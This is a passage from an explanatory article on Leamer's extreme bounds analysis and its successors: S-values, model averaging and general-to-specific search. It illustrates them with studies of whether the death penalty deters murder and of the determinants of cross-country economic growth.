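where d is the amount by which the dropped variable rises with each unit of fertilizer when the other controls stay the same.

The next step is to show that b′ and c have no correlation across samples. Both are weighted sums of the yields. The weights in b′ come from fertilizer and the controls that remain. The weights in c come from the part of the dropped variable that fertilizer and those controls cannot predict. A regression makes this unpredictable part uncorrelated with all of them, so if the errors are independent and equally variable, b′ and c are uncorrelated too. Their covariance is

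0 = r × s_b × s_c + d × s_c²

where r is the correlation between b and c. Solving for d gives −r × s_b/s_c. Putting this into the first equation, with t_b = b/s_b and t_c = c/s_c, gives

b′ = s_b × (t_b − r × t_c)

Since r lies between −1 and 1, r × t_c is never larger than t_c in absolute value. So if t_b is larger than t_c in absolute value, subtracting r × t_c from t_b cannot change its sign, and b′ has the same sign as b. The same algebra holds for the usual calculated standard errors even when the assumption about the errors is false.

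In his lecture slides *S-values*, Leamer (2015) concludes that anyone who wants to change a coefficient's sign should omit variables with bigger t-statistics than that coefficient's. This does not always work. With 100 plots and an error variance of 1, fertilizer has a t-statistic of 3.5, while the two kinds of sun have 8.2 and −8.2. Dropping afternoon sun reverses the sign of the fertilizer coefficient, but dropping morning sun makes the coefficient larger.

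The theorem also covers only one omission at a time. Dropping each variable separately doesn't always find every possible change of sign among the subset regressions, although Leamer conjectured in the slides that it would. In a small counterexample, fertilizer has a coefficient of 0.5, and three controls each have a coefficient of −0.35 and a correlation of 0.5 with fertilizer, but are uncorrelated with one another. With 400 plots and an error variance of 1, fertilizer has a t-statistic of 5.00 and each control has −4.95. Dropping one control reduces the fertilizer coefficient to 0.15, dropping two reduces it to 0.03, and dropping all three gives −0.025. Extreme bounds would reveal this reversal, because they always include the regression with no doubtful variables.

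### Ruling out specifications that fit badly

The specifications at the ends of the range may fit the data much worse than the full regression. In the farm example, both extreme estimates come from regressions with an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the full regression. Leamer and Leonard proposed limiting the search to coefficients inside a likelihood region, such as the values that a joint test at the 5 percent level would not reject. Cooley and LeRoy had already used such bounds in a 1981 study of the demand for money.

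With 100 plots and an error variance of 1, this restriction narrows the farmer's range from [−0.21, 1.21] to about [0.22, 0.78]. The effect of fertilizer is now clearly positive. With an error variance of 25, however, the likelihood region contains the whole circle, so the restriction does not narrow the range.

With this restriction, the range shrinks towards the full regression's estimate as the number of plots grows, because the likelihood region shrinks too. That is reasonable if the full regression is adequate and the only question is whether the farmer can simplify it. It is less reasonable if he doubts that all the measured variables belong in the regression. In the class-size studies, holding total spending constant distorted the comparison, and a better fit would not have corrected it.

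Granger and Uhlig (1988), in *Reasonable Extreme Bounds Analysis*, proposed a similar limit that keeps only specifications whose R² is at least a chosen fraction of the full regression's R². With a threshold of 90 percent, the farmer's range is 0.05 to 0.95, and the sign is robust. With a threshold of 80 percent, the range is −0.09 to 1.09, and the sign is fragile. The sign becomes fragile when the threshold drops below about 87 percent. R² is easier to explain than a likelihood region, but there is no standard threshold, so the analyst has to choose one.

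### Adding the standard errors

In their 1992 study of economic growth, Ross Levine and David Renelt added sampling error to the bounds, which originally included only the estimates. They kept a few standard variables in every regression and added up to three others from a larger pool, trying all the combinations. The upper bound was the highest value of the coefficient plus two standard errors, and the lower bound was the lowest value minus two standard errors. They found few robust relationships, counting a variable as robust only if its coefficient stayed significant and kept the same sign at both bounds.

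On the farm, with 100 plots and an error variance of 1, the lowest of the four estimates is −0.167 and the highest is 1.167, each with a standard error of 0.15. The Levine–Renelt range is therefore −0.46 to 1.46. Levine and Renelt used ordinary subsets of the variables, so their test still depends on how the analyst defines those variables.

A variable can fail this test even when every specification gives the same estimate. If all four regressions gave 0.5, but one had a standard error of 0.3, the lower bound would be −0.1. The problem would then be too little data, which more plots would fix. Readers need to see the estimates and standard errors separately to know whether a variable failed because the estimates differed or because they were imprecise.

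### S-values

Leamer later proposed reporting an S-value, with S for "sturdy", alongside the t-statistic. The S-value is the centre of the range of estimates divided by half the width of the range. If its absolute value is above 1, the whole range lies on one side of zero. The farmer's original bounds of 0.5 ± 0.707 give an S-value of 0.71, so the sign of the estimate is fragile.

He did not intend S-values for the original bounds because those allow prior variances of zero and infinity. A person whose prior variance is zero learns nothing from data. In *Sets of Posterior Means with Bounded Variance Priors*, Leamer (1982) had shown that the posterior means still form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, if the prior covariance matrix lies between an upper and a lower limit. The analyst can read a new pair of bounds from the ellipsoid's edges.

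He still has to choose the limits. Leamer (2016), in *S-values*, bases them on a question that people may find easier to answer: before seeing the data, how much of the variation in the outcome would you expect the variables to explain? The calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale every variable, including the outcome, to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. If all the coefficients have independent priors centred on zero, the expected R² is then the sum of their prior variances.
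2. Divide the expected R² equally among the k explanatory variables, so that each coefficient has a prior variance of R²/k.
3. Choose a low and a high value for the expected R² to get the lower and upper limits. Between the limits, the priors may be correlated.

Leamer proposed three ranges for the expected R²: a wide one from 0.1 to 1, a "pessimistic" one from 0.1 to 0.5, and an "optimistic" one from 0.5 to 1. With 67 explanatory variables, as in a well-known dataset on economic growth, even an expected R² of 1 gives each coefficient a prior standard deviation of only 0.12. Cinelli's software lets the researcher give larger prior variances to favourite variables, which brings back some of the judgment that the convention was supposed to replace.

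For the farm with 100 plots and an error variance of 1, the widest of Leamer's ranges runs from 0.33 to 0.58, with an S-value of 3.7. Under the original bounds, the sign was fragile on the same data. The results differ because Leamer's lower limit on the prior variance rules out certainty that afternoon sun has no effect, and 100 plots with little noise are enough to outweigh any other prior opinion. With more plots, the range would keep shrinking towards 0.5, so an estimate with a high S-value can still be biased by a variable that the farmer didn't measure.

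An S-value also does not replace the t-statistic. If the error variance is 25, the same calculation gives a range of 0.14 to 0.68 and an S-value of 1.5, so the estimate is positive under every prior in the set. But its t-statistic in the full regression is only 0.71, so another 100 plots could easily give a negative estimate.

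## What did the method show about executions and murder?

Leamer demonstrated his method on the question of whether executions deter murder. Until 1975 most research suggested that they do not. In 1959 the criminologist Thorsten Sellin reported that murder rates were at least as high in states that used the death penalty as in similar states that had abolished it. The economist Isaac Ehrlich thought such comparisons were too crude to test deterrence, according to *Does the death penalty save lives*. In 1975 he published a regression analysis of national data from the 1930s to 1969, which suggested that each execution had saved about eight lives.

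Ehrlich's result depended on his control variables. In the raw figures, the homicide rate tended to rise when the risk of execution rose. The relationship became negative only when he controlled for other influences on murder.

The study came out after the Supreme Court had in effect halted executions in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). The government's lawyers presented Ehrlich's findings to the Court in a later case. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the Court allowed executions again and cited his paper, although the lead opinion called the statistical evidence inconclusive. Executions resumed in January 1977.

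Critics soon found that Ehrlich's result changed with the functional form, the controls and especially the sample. Angrist and Pischke recount that the deterrent effect seemed to depend on including the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose. William Bowers and Glenn Pierce, and later Peter Passell and John Taylor, argued that something else might have caused the rise in murders. Ehrlich replied that the 1960s belonged in the sample because the risk of execution had changed so much. A regression does need such changes to estimate an effect, but much else about American life changed in the same decade, so an omitted variable could easily have produced the same pattern.

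### Five researchers and one dataset

Leamer's example in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* uses data that his student Walter McManus had studied, on murder rates in 44 states in 1950, rather than Ehrlich's national series. The data are a cross-section, with one observation for each state, although Angrist and Pischke call the example a time-series investigation. It is closer to a second study by Ehrlich, published in 1977, which also compared states.

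The regression has fourteen explanatory variables in three groups:

- **Punishment:** the chance that a murder leads to a conviction, the chance that a conviction leads to an execution, the median time served for murder, and whether the state executed anyone.
- **Economic:** median family income, the share of families with less than half of that income, unemployment, and labour force participation.
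- **Social:** the percentages of people who were nonwhite, aged 15 to 24, urban and male, the percentage of families with both husband and wife present, and whether the state was southern.

With all fourteen variables included, the estimated effect of one more execution was −13.22 murders, with a standard error of 7.2. Leamer joked that with such a good return, the government might want to draft people at random for execution. But the t-statistic is only about 1.8, so the estimate is not significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the specification is correct.

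Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables were doubtful. The right winger is sure only that punishment matters. The rational maximizer thinks criminals respond to incentives, including economic ones. The eye-for-an-eye researcher is sure only about the risk of execution, which depends on both the chance of conviction and the chance of execution after conviction. The bleeding heart blames poverty. The last researcher sees murder as a crime of passion and doubts that punishment affects it. Leamer ran each analysis twice, treating the indicator for states with executions as free in one run and doubtful in the other. The table leaves this indicator out of the list of free variables.

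| Researcher | Free variables | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chances of conviction and execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

The right winger can estimate that each execution saves anywhere from 0.86 to 22.56 lives, depending on how he combines the doubtful variables. The sign of his estimates is therefore robust, but the largest is 26 times the smallest. The rational maximizer gets a much narrower range because he always includes the economic variables as well. For the other three researchers, executions might save lives or lead to more murders. Leamer suggested that they could increase murders by brutalizing society.

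The eye-for-an-eye researcher differs from the right winger only in treating time served as doubtful. This makes the sign of the executions coefficient fragile, but only barely, because the upper bound is 1.91.

The last two rows are weaker evidence of fragility than they appear. Both researchers treat the chance of execution itself as a doubtful variable, so they allow regressions that leave it out, which amounts to setting its effect to zero. Their ranges therefore had to include zero whatever the data were, and the data determined only how far the ranges extended on either side.

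Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed". He accepted that a researcher could credibly narrow the assumptions, but he did not think that any set wide enough to be credible would give a sharp answer. In a 1982 paper he had tried a narrower set of priors, with inconclusive results. He also warned that the example ignored reverse causation. States may have imposed the death penalty because they had a lot of crime, which would make executions look less effective than they were.

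Leamer's verdict depends on treating all five researchers' views as credible. A reader who agrees with the rational maximizer can reasonably say that these data suggest deterrence whichever social variables the regression includes. But that reader still has to allow for sampling error, because forty-four states is a small sample for a regression with fourteen variables.

### Ehrlich's reply

Ehrlich and Liu (1999), in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, tried to discredit extreme bounds analysis by applying it to less controversial questions, using well-known models of consumer demand, production and investment in human capital (skills and education). They found that it would make basic economic laws look fragile, including the law of demand (people buy less of a good when its price rises). They argued that the method went wrong because it didn't use economic theory to determine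 which variables to treat as doubtful.

They then ran their own sensitivity analysis of murder and related crimes, using state data from 1940 and 1950. They chose these years partly because they were the most recent in which most states still executed people fairly often. They used the economic theory of crime to identify possible biases and checked whether correcting for them changed the results, rather than allowing any combination of doubtful variables. They found more support for deterrence but did not claim to have settled the question.

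The demand example shows that a relationship can be fragile in one dataset and still be real. This does not contradict Leamer, who said only that his data could not support a conclusion about deterrence either way. Ehrlich and Liu's own analysis challenges him more, but it requires a theory for choosing what to hold constant. The theory of crime gives good reasons to include punishments and incomes, as the rational maximizer did. It gives much less guidance about social conditions, or about the shape of the relationship between executions and murder.

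### What later data added

After 1976, states brought back the death penalty at different times and used it at very different rates, which gave economists new data. In 2003 Hashem Dezhbakhsh, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied 3,054 counties from 1977 to 1996 and estimated that each execution deterred 18 murders. Two years later John Donohue and Justin Wolfers showed that modest changes could reverse the result, such as leaving out Texas or California. The original study had used several variables on Republican voting to predict punishments, and combining them into one could also reverse the result.

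Cohen-Cole, Durlauf and colleagues (2007), in *Model Uncertainty and the Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment*, tried to resolve this dispute with model averaging, which combines estimates from many models and gives more weight to those with more support. They built 12,288 specifications from the choices on which the two teams differed and from six measures of execution risk. The averaged estimate was 49 lives saved per execution, but the standard deviation was 39. In about a quarter of the models, executions increased murder. The averaged estimate showed lives saved under four of the six risk measures and lives lost under the other two.

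They preferred averaging to extreme bounds because they thought the bounds suited only a policymaker who would reject any policy that might backfire under even one model. Their histogram of weighted estimates gives more information than a pair of bounds. In it, an execution has a 47 percent probability of preventing at least 20 murders and a 15 percent probability of causing at least 20. These probabilities apply only if one of the 12,288 models is adequate, and the models use only assumptions that at least one of the two teams had made.

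Durlauf, Fu and Navarro (2011), in *Capital Punishment and Deterrence*, used the same county data to find out which assumptions determined the answer. They estimated twenty models that differed in four ways:

- whether the effect of executions was the same in every state;
- whether the model was linear or logistic;
- how the model represented a potential murderer's chances of arrest, a death sentence and execution;
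- how it handled counties with no murders in a given year.

In a linear model, a given increase in the risk of execution changes the murder rate by the same amount everywhere, whereas in a logistic model it changes the rate by about the same proportion everywhere, provided murder is rare.

For an average death penalty state, the estimates ranged from 63 more murders per execution to 21 lives saved. Executions saved lives in all six linear models with the same effect in every state, and led to more murders in the other fourteen. The other two choices made little difference to the sign. The standard errors were so large that none of the twenty models could rule out an effect of zero. When the researchers weighted the models by their fit, almost all the weight went to two logistic models in which each execution led to about 15 more murders, with standard errors of about 12. Durlauf and colleagues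 considered this very weak evidence that executions increase murder.

These models show more clearly than Leamer's five researchers what the disagreement is about. An economist who believes the 2003 result has to defend two assumptions. Durlauf and colleagues find both unappealing on theoretical grounds, because states differ and a linear model can predict a murder rate below zero.

### The 2012 review and current policy

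A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded in 1978 that the available studies provided "no useful evidence" on deterrence. A new Council committee reviewed the research done since *Gregg* and reached much the same conclusion in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012). It found that the studies did not show whether capital punishment increases murder, decreases it or has no effect, and recommended against using them to decide policy. It credited some of them with showing how fragile the claims on both sides were.

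The committee thought the research had deeper problems than the choice of control variables. The relevant question is whether the death penalty deters more murders than the alternative, usually a long prison sentence, but none of the studies measured how severe the alternative was. States with harsher death penalty policies may also have harsher prison sentences, so a regression can fail to separate their effects. Leamer's 1950 example did include time served, and treating that variable as doubtful was enough to make the sign of the estimated effect of executions uncertain.

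Researchers also had to assume how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. Only 15 percent of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, and researchers calculated the risk in several ways, with different results. The committee saw no basis for choosing among these methods and doubted that potential murderers could estimate the risk at all.

It recommended better data on prison sentences, research on how potential murderers perceive the risks, and methods that use weaker assumptions to put bounds on the death penalty's effect on homicide. Economists have since calculated such bounds using state data from 1975 and 1977. Under the weakest assumptions, the sign of the effect was unclear. Some stronger assumptions implied that the death penalty increases homicide, and others that it reduces homicide.

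Another approach is to study policy changes in single states. In *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, Oliphant (2022) studied Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania, which had suspended executions. He compared each state with a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble it before the suspension. Homicides fell relative to the comparison in all four, but not by a statistically significant amount. He therefore found no sign of a large deterrent effect. But these states had executed few people in the preceding decades, so the results are weak evidence about a state such as Texas.

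The 2012 review remains the main reference. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, last updated in September 2026, still relies on it and cites no newer review. Public officials have nevertheless made confident claims for and against deterrence. President Trump's executive order *Restoring the Death Penalty and Protecting Public Safety* (2025) calls capital punishment "an essential tool for deterring" the worst crimes, and Bloomberg Law reported that in April 2026 the Justice Department recommended using it more widely. A Kansas judge wrote in an April 2025 order, quoted by Hands Off Cain, that murder rates "are and have been independent" of the death penalty. The 2012 committee would not have endorsed either claim, since it warned that a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there is none.

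## What did it show about the causes of economic growth?

Extreme bounds analysis became much better known when economists used it to study why some countries grow faster than others. A typical growth regression covers about a hundred countries and relates each country's average growth in income per person over about thirty years to characteristics such as schooling, investment, inflation and political stability. Robert Barro published an influential regression of this kind in 1991, and other economists followed with variables of their own. In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (1997), Sala-i-Martin collected about 60 variables that had been significant in at least one regression.

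Theory does little to narrow the list of possible causes of growth. Nearly every theory of growth includes the "level of technology", which in practice means anything that affects how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Taxes, monopolies, the weather and attitudes to work all qualify. Sala-i-Martin said that a good theorist "could make almost any variable affect the level of technology". The theories are also compatible with one another, so evidence that education matters is not evidence against a theory about banks. Even economists who agree that efficient government matters can disagree about whether to measure it by corruption or by the quality of the bureaucracy.

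Economists have proposed more variables to explain growth than there are countries in the world, and a regression cannot estimate more coefficients than it has observations. Growth researchers therefore had to leave most of these variables out of any one regression, and a variable that was significant with one set of controls often lost its significance with another.

### What survived Levine and Renelt's test

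In *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (1992), Levine and Renelt kept four variables in every regression: income at the start of the period, the investment rate, secondary school enrolment and population growth. To pass their test, a variable had to keep its sign and stay significant whichever controls they added from a pool of variables that earlier studies had linked to growth.

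Countries that invested a larger share of their GDP grew faster, but almost no other variable had a robust relationship with growth. The investment share was in turn robustly related to the ratio of trade to GDP. Levine and Renelt thought that government policy as a whole seemed to matter, but they found almost no single policy indicator with a strong relationship to growth that was independent of the others. Bad policies often occur together. A government that lets inflation run high may also be distorting its exchange rate, and a regression on a hundred countries has little information to separate their effects.

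Holding investment constant can also hide part of a factor's effect on growth. If political stability makes a country grow by encouraging people to build factories, a regression that compares countries with equal investment will miss that effect. The class-size studies that held spending constant had a similar problem. Levine and Renelt's test therefore shows only whether a policy affects growth other than through investment, which is a narrower question than whether the policy works.

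Some of their results also depended on assuming that every relationship is linear. *A non-linear sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2000) relaxed that assumption and found that several policy variables, including distortions of the real exchange rate, had robust negative effects on growth.

### Sala-i-Martin's millions of regressions

Some readers concluded from Levine and Renelt that nothing could be learned from growth regressions. Sala-i-Martin thought the test was at fault. If a coefficient has any chance of falling on either side of zero, a researcher who runs enough regressions will eventually find one in which it changes sign or loses significance. The variable then fails the test because of that one regression, however badly the regression fits the data.

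Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed looking at the whole distribution of estimates. He kept three variables in every regression, all measured in 1960: income per person, life expectancy and primary school enrolment. That left 59 variables to test. He tested each one alongside every possible trio of the other 58, which took 30,856 regressions per variable. He used only trios partly because his computer could run only about 2,000 regressions a minute. Without any fixed variables, running every regression of the same size would have taken about four years.

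For each regression he calculated how much of the coefficient's estimated distribution lay on one side of zero. He then averaged these shares across the regressions, giving each one a weight:

weight of regression j = likelihood of regression j / sum of the likelihoods of all 30,856 regressions

The likelihood is higher when a regression fits the data better. Adding variables always improves the fit, so he gave every regression the same number of variables to keep the comparison fair. A variable passed if the weighted share was above 95 percent.

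Only one of the 59 variables passed the extreme bounds test, whereas 21 passed when judged by the weighted share. The table shows the weighted share for five of the 59, along with a simple average that treats all the regressions equally.

| Variable | Extreme bounds | Regressions where significant | Weighted share | Unweighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian share of population | 0.0038 to 0.1266 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
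| Years open to trade | −0.0025 to 0.0438 | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Revolutions and coups | −0.0377 to 0.0358 | 2.81% | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| Financial development (liquid liabilities) | −0.0335 to 0.0802 | 69.32% | 73.5% | 96.2% |
| Growth in terms of trade | −0.3437 to 0.2348 | 0.05% | 51.1% | 62.8% |

The second and last rows support his case well. Openness was significant in nearly every regression and the terms of trade in almost none, yet extreme bounds analysis gave both the same label. Income in 1960 also failed when he tested it the same way, because its bounds, −0.0336 and 0.0009, had opposite signs. Yet it was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions, and its average coefficient implied that poor countries were closing about 1.8 percent of the gap each year, other things equal. Investment, the main variable to pass the test in the 1992 study, failed with Sala-i-Martin's fixed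 variables and pool of controls, although it was significant in 97 percent of the regressions.

The third and fourth rows are less reassuring about his alternative. Revolutions and coups passed because a few regressions that fitted very well received nearly all the weight. Sala-i-Martin recognized that if growth affects one of the explanatory variables, a regression that includes it may fit well for the wrong reason and dominate the average. In his table, six of the 21 variables drop below 95 percent without the weights, although his text mentions only four. His threshold was also lenient, because an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 percent level corresponds to a share of 97.5 percent, which 17 of the variables reached.

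Leamer replied that reporting a distribution of estimates is the ad hoc step. The 30,856 regressions come from whatever trios a particular list of variables happens to produce, so they are not a random sample of anything. Adding ten more measures of schooling to the list would put schooling in many more trios and change the shares, even though nobody had learned anything about growth. An average over regressions needs a reason for its weights, and weighting every trio equally is itself an opinion about which regressions are plausible. But Sala-i-Martin also has a point against the way Levine and Renelt used the bounds. Leamer wanted a set of assumptions that people could credibly hold, and nobody had defended each of the thousands of combinations that could now make a result count as fragile.

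Most of the 21 variables were of little use to a government. They included location in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, distance from the equator, and the shares of the population belonging to five religions. Others, such as the rule of law and years of open trade, had some connection with policy. Government spending, inflation and most measures of trade restrictions failed the test. Sala-i-Martin then repeated the exercise with investment in every regression, which brought the total number of regressions close to four million. Wars and revolutions no longer passed, and he suggested that they had slowed growth by discouraging investment.

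### Changing the countries

These tests varied the controls but did not account for unusual countries. Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, reanalyzed Sala-i-Martin's data with a method that identifies and excludes outliers, the countries that don't follow the general pattern. In a regression with only his three fixed variables, the method excluded Botswana, Guyana, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. When they added the other variables one at a time, several, including inflation and growth in the terms of trade, became significant only after the outliers were excluded.

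Sturm and de Haan combined this method with Sala-i-Martin's averaging and concluded that five variables mattered: years open to trade, investment in equipment, the Muslim share of the population, location in Latin America, and location in sub-Saharan Africa. The Confucian share was not among them, although it was the only variable that had been robust to every choice of controls. It is zero in most countries and mainly distinguishes a few East Asian economies that grew very fast. A result can therefore be robust to thousands of changes in the controls and still depend on a handful of observations. However, leaving those economies out is not obviously right, since a theory of growth ought to explain them.

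### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging gives an explicit reason for the weights. The researcher assigns a prior probability to each model and uses the data to update it. Leamer had worked out much of the method in his 1978 book, but it needed a great deal of computing. Carmen Fernández, Eduardo Ley and Mark Steel applied it in 2001 to part of Sala-i-Martin's data, with 41 variables and 72 countries. Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, objected that a full Bayesian analysis requires priors for every coefficient in every model, which researchers had chosen more or less arbitrarily. They used an approximation for cases where the data contain much more information than the priors:

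weight of model j ∝ p × T^(−k/2) × SSE^(−T/2)

Here p is the prior probability of the model, T is the number of countries, k is the number of explanatory variables and SSE is the sum of the squared residuals. The researcher divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1. If b is the estimate of a coefficient in one model and v is its variance, then

average estimate = sum of (weight × b)

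variance = sum of (weight × v) + sum of (weight × (b − average estimate)²)

A model that leaves a variable out contributes an estimate of zero. The first part of the variance is ordinary sampling uncertainty, averaged over the models. The second part measures how much the estimates differ across models. It covers only the part of what Leamer called misspecification uncertainty that comes from choosing among the models on the list.

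With 88 countries, as in the 2004 study, the weights are very sensitive to fit. If two models have the same number of variables and prior probability, the one with a sum of squared residuals 10 percent lower gets about 100 times the weight. An extra variable multiplies the weight by 88^(−1/2), or about 0.11, so it has to reduce the sum by about 5 percent to offset that penalty.

The researcher also has to decide how many variables to expect. Giving every model the same prior probability favors large models: with 67 candidate variables, more than 99 percent of the probability falls on models with at least 25. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues thought few economists expected so many. They assumed an average of seven, which gave each candidate a prior probability of 7/67, or 10.4 percent, of belonging in the equation. Under this assumption, an extra variable must improve the fit by more than it would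 under equal model probabilities, reducing the sum of squared residuals by about 9.5 percent.

There were about 1.5 × 10²⁰ possible models, so they estimated a random sample of about 89 million. They then added up the weights of all the models that contained each variable, which gave the probability that the variable belonged in the equation. They called a variable "significant" if the data had raised this probability above 10.4 percent, and 18 variables qualified. The leading ones were:

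- location in East Asia, with a probability of 82 percent;
- primary school enrolment in 1960, with 80 percent;
- the price of investment goods, with 77 percent and a negative effect;
- income in 1960, with 69 percent and a negative effect;
- the share of a country's land in the tropics, with 56 percent and a negative effect.

Calling the other 13 variables significant overstates the evidence for them. None reached 50 percent, so even after seeing the data, a reader who shares the authors' priors should think that each one probably does not belong in the equation. For government consumption, the last of the 18, the probability was 10.4 percent both before and after seeing the data, to the precision reported.

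The method still gives more useful information than a pass-or-fail test. In models that include primary schooling, a 10-point rise in enrolment goes with about 0.27 percentage points more growth a year. Averaging in the models that leave it out reduces this to about 0.21. By comparison, in a single regression with all 67 variables, only one was significant even at the 10 percent level, because 88 countries are too few to estimate so many coefficients precisely.

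The results also depend on how many variables the researcher expects the growth model to include. When Sala-i-Martin and colleagues raised the expected number from 5 to 28, the probability that the East Asia variable belongs in the model fell from 89 to 46 percent, while the probability for the Confucian share of the population rose from 14 to 78 percent. The two variables identify much the same countries, and knowing that a country is in the fast-growing region does very little to explain why it grew fast. The probability for primary schooling rose from 71 to 95 percent, so its importance depended less on the expected number of variables.

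### Starting with everything

Hendry and other economists associated with the London School of Economics preferred to search for one good model, using the general-to-specific method of starting with all the candidates and testing which to drop. Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez automated it in the 1990s. As Hoover (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing in Econometric Models*, describes their procedure for growth data, the computer does the following:

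1. It drops a variable with a low t-statistic and checks that the smaller regression still passes a set of tests, for example that the coefficients are stable across the sample. If it fails, the variable goes back in.
2. It continues until every remaining variable is significant or cannot be removed without failing a test.
3. It repeats the search from several starting points, since the first variable dropped can affect everything that follows, and compares the final models.
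4. It does all this in two overlapping parts of the sample and keeps only the variables chosen in both.

This is a specification search, which Leamer and others had blamed for meaningless t-statistics. Hoover and Perez thought the damage depended on how the search was done, and that they could measure it with simulations. In *Truth and Robustness in Cross‐country Growth Regressions* (2004), they took 36 real variables for 107 countries, picked some at random, and used them to generate artificial growth rates, so they knew which variables belonged in the equation. They generated growth rates 100 times for each of 30 equations with no true variables, and did the same for equations with 3, 7 and 14 true variables.

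The table shows how often each method accepted a false variable and how often it found a true one. The second rate is relative to that of a researcher who already knows the right equation and only has to test its coefficients. Even that researcher would miss some true variables because of sampling error. All three methods used tests at the 5 percent level.

| True variables | Levine–Renelt: false accepted | Levine–Renelt: true found | Sala-i-Martin: false accepted | Sala-i-Martin: true found | General-to-specific: false accepted | General-to-specific: true found |
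|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | – | 5.5% | – | 3.8% | – |
| 3 | 0.02% | 43% | 26% | 77% | 3.9% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 13% | 29% | 110% | 4.1% | 93% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 4% | 27% | 67% | 5.1% | 82% |

Levine and Renelt's method almost never accepted a false variable, but it rejected most of the true ones too. It rejected true variables most often when there were many of them, probably because each regression contained only four variables. With 14 true variables, every regression left out at least ten, and the omissions could easily change an estimate's sign. When seven variables were true, Sala-i-Martin's method accepted eight or nine of the 29 false ones on average, compared with about one for the general-to-specific search. The figure of 110 percent for Sala-i-Martin's method means that it found true variables more often than the researcher who knew the equation, but only because it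 accepted variables so readily.

Hoover says Sala-i-Martin's method requires a variable to be significant in at least 95 percent of the regressions. Only three of the 59 variables in the 1997 study would have met that rule, while 21 passed the weighted rule Sala-i-Martin used. If the simulations used Hoover's version of the rule, they may have understated how permissive the original was.

The simulations are strong evidence that 1990s growth researchers were wrong to read "fragile" as "unimportant". They also show that a careful search can avoid the spurious relationships that stepwise regression finds in pure noise. But Hoover and Perez built their simulated data to suit the search. The right variables were always among the candidates, every relationship was linear, and growth never affected its own causes. Leamer's main worry was that economists can't assume any of this about real data.

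Hendry and Krolzig argued for the method in *We Ran One Regression* (2004), whose title is a joke at Sala-i-Martin's expense. They report that Hendry received the Fernández, Ley and Steel data by email and returned a finished model in under 15 minutes. The "one regression" is the starting one with all 41 variables, which their software then reduced. They used a 2.5 percent significance level, so if none of the variables mattered and they were all uncorrelated, about one would be kept by chance. Their final model had 16 variables and explained 91 percent of the variation in growth.

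Hendry and Krolzig also applied the software to Hoover and Perez's data, which had 62 candidate variables and 138 countries, with estimates in place of missing figures. This time the final model had five variables and explained 44 percent of the variation. It matched the model Hoover and Perez found with a different version of the search, so the choice of software and analyst made little difference. The choice of data mattered a great deal, since only investment in equipment and the Confucian share appeared in both of Hendry and Krolzig's models.

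They suggested that the difference might come from which countries had complete data, from the filled-in values, or from growth affecting its supposed causes. Hendry and Krolzig acknowledged that their argument covered only the selection of variables. The argument assumes that the true process is a special case of the starting regression, which they found "hard to believe here". Their 15-minute model is therefore good evidence that luck alone did not produce the results, but weak evidence about what would happen if a country changed its policies.

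### Revising the income data

In 2010, Antonio Ciccone and Marek Jarociński tested whether changing only the growth figures would change which variables appeared important. Most growth researchers take these figures from the Penn World Table, a database of national incomes adjusted for differences in prices. Its compilers revise past figures as they get better information, so two versions can give different growth rates for the same country and period. Ciccone and Jarociński applied the 2004 study's averaging method to successive versions of the table and found that each revision substantially changed the list of important variables.

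The weighting formula helps to explain why. With 88 countries, a revision that raises one model's sum of squared residuals by 5 percent relative to another's cuts its relative weight to less than an eighth of what it was. If the two models contain different variables, the probabilities of those variables change too. A variable can look important because of income figures for a few countries, which the next version of the table will correct. Tests that varied only the controls would not have revealed this.

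Errors in the income data are also systematic. Dawson, DeJuan and colleagues found in *Economic information versus quality variation in cross-country data* that the quality of the Penn data varies with countries' growth rates and level of development. This seemed to cause little trouble for regressions testing whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, but serious trouble for estimates involving how much incomes fluctuate. The catch-up result is therefore more reliable than many others.

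Ciccone and Jarociński blamed much of the instability on treating all the candidate variables as equally plausible, and found that stronger prior opinions made the results more stable. Rockey and Temple (2015) re-examined the problem using newer versions of the table and a method that limits this agnosticism. Stronger priors reduce the number of models that can rank first because of a small improvement in fit. But the extra stability comes from the economist's judgment, and a second economist with different priors could get an equally stable list of different variables.

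Later researchers used model averaging to study which variables matter together, which broad theories of growth have most support, and whether growth in Africa has different determinants (studies cited in Bruns and Ioannidis 2019). Other work addresses reverse causation, since fast growth can attract investment as well as result from it. Mendez (2026), in *Results Report*, demonstrates software that averages models for 73 countries from 1960 to 2000 while allowing past growth to affect the explanatory variables. The cross-country averages above all assumed no such effect. The analyst still has to supply the list of candidate variables.

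## What do statistical critics say is wrong with extreme bounds?

Ehrlich and Liu rejected extreme bounds analysis because it ignored economic theory. Other critics had already objected to it on statistical grounds. The best-known of these critiques is *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* (1985), by Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker. They found Leamer's account of the problems in econometrics entertaining and perceptive, but thought his method was the wrong way to solve them.

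### The demand for money

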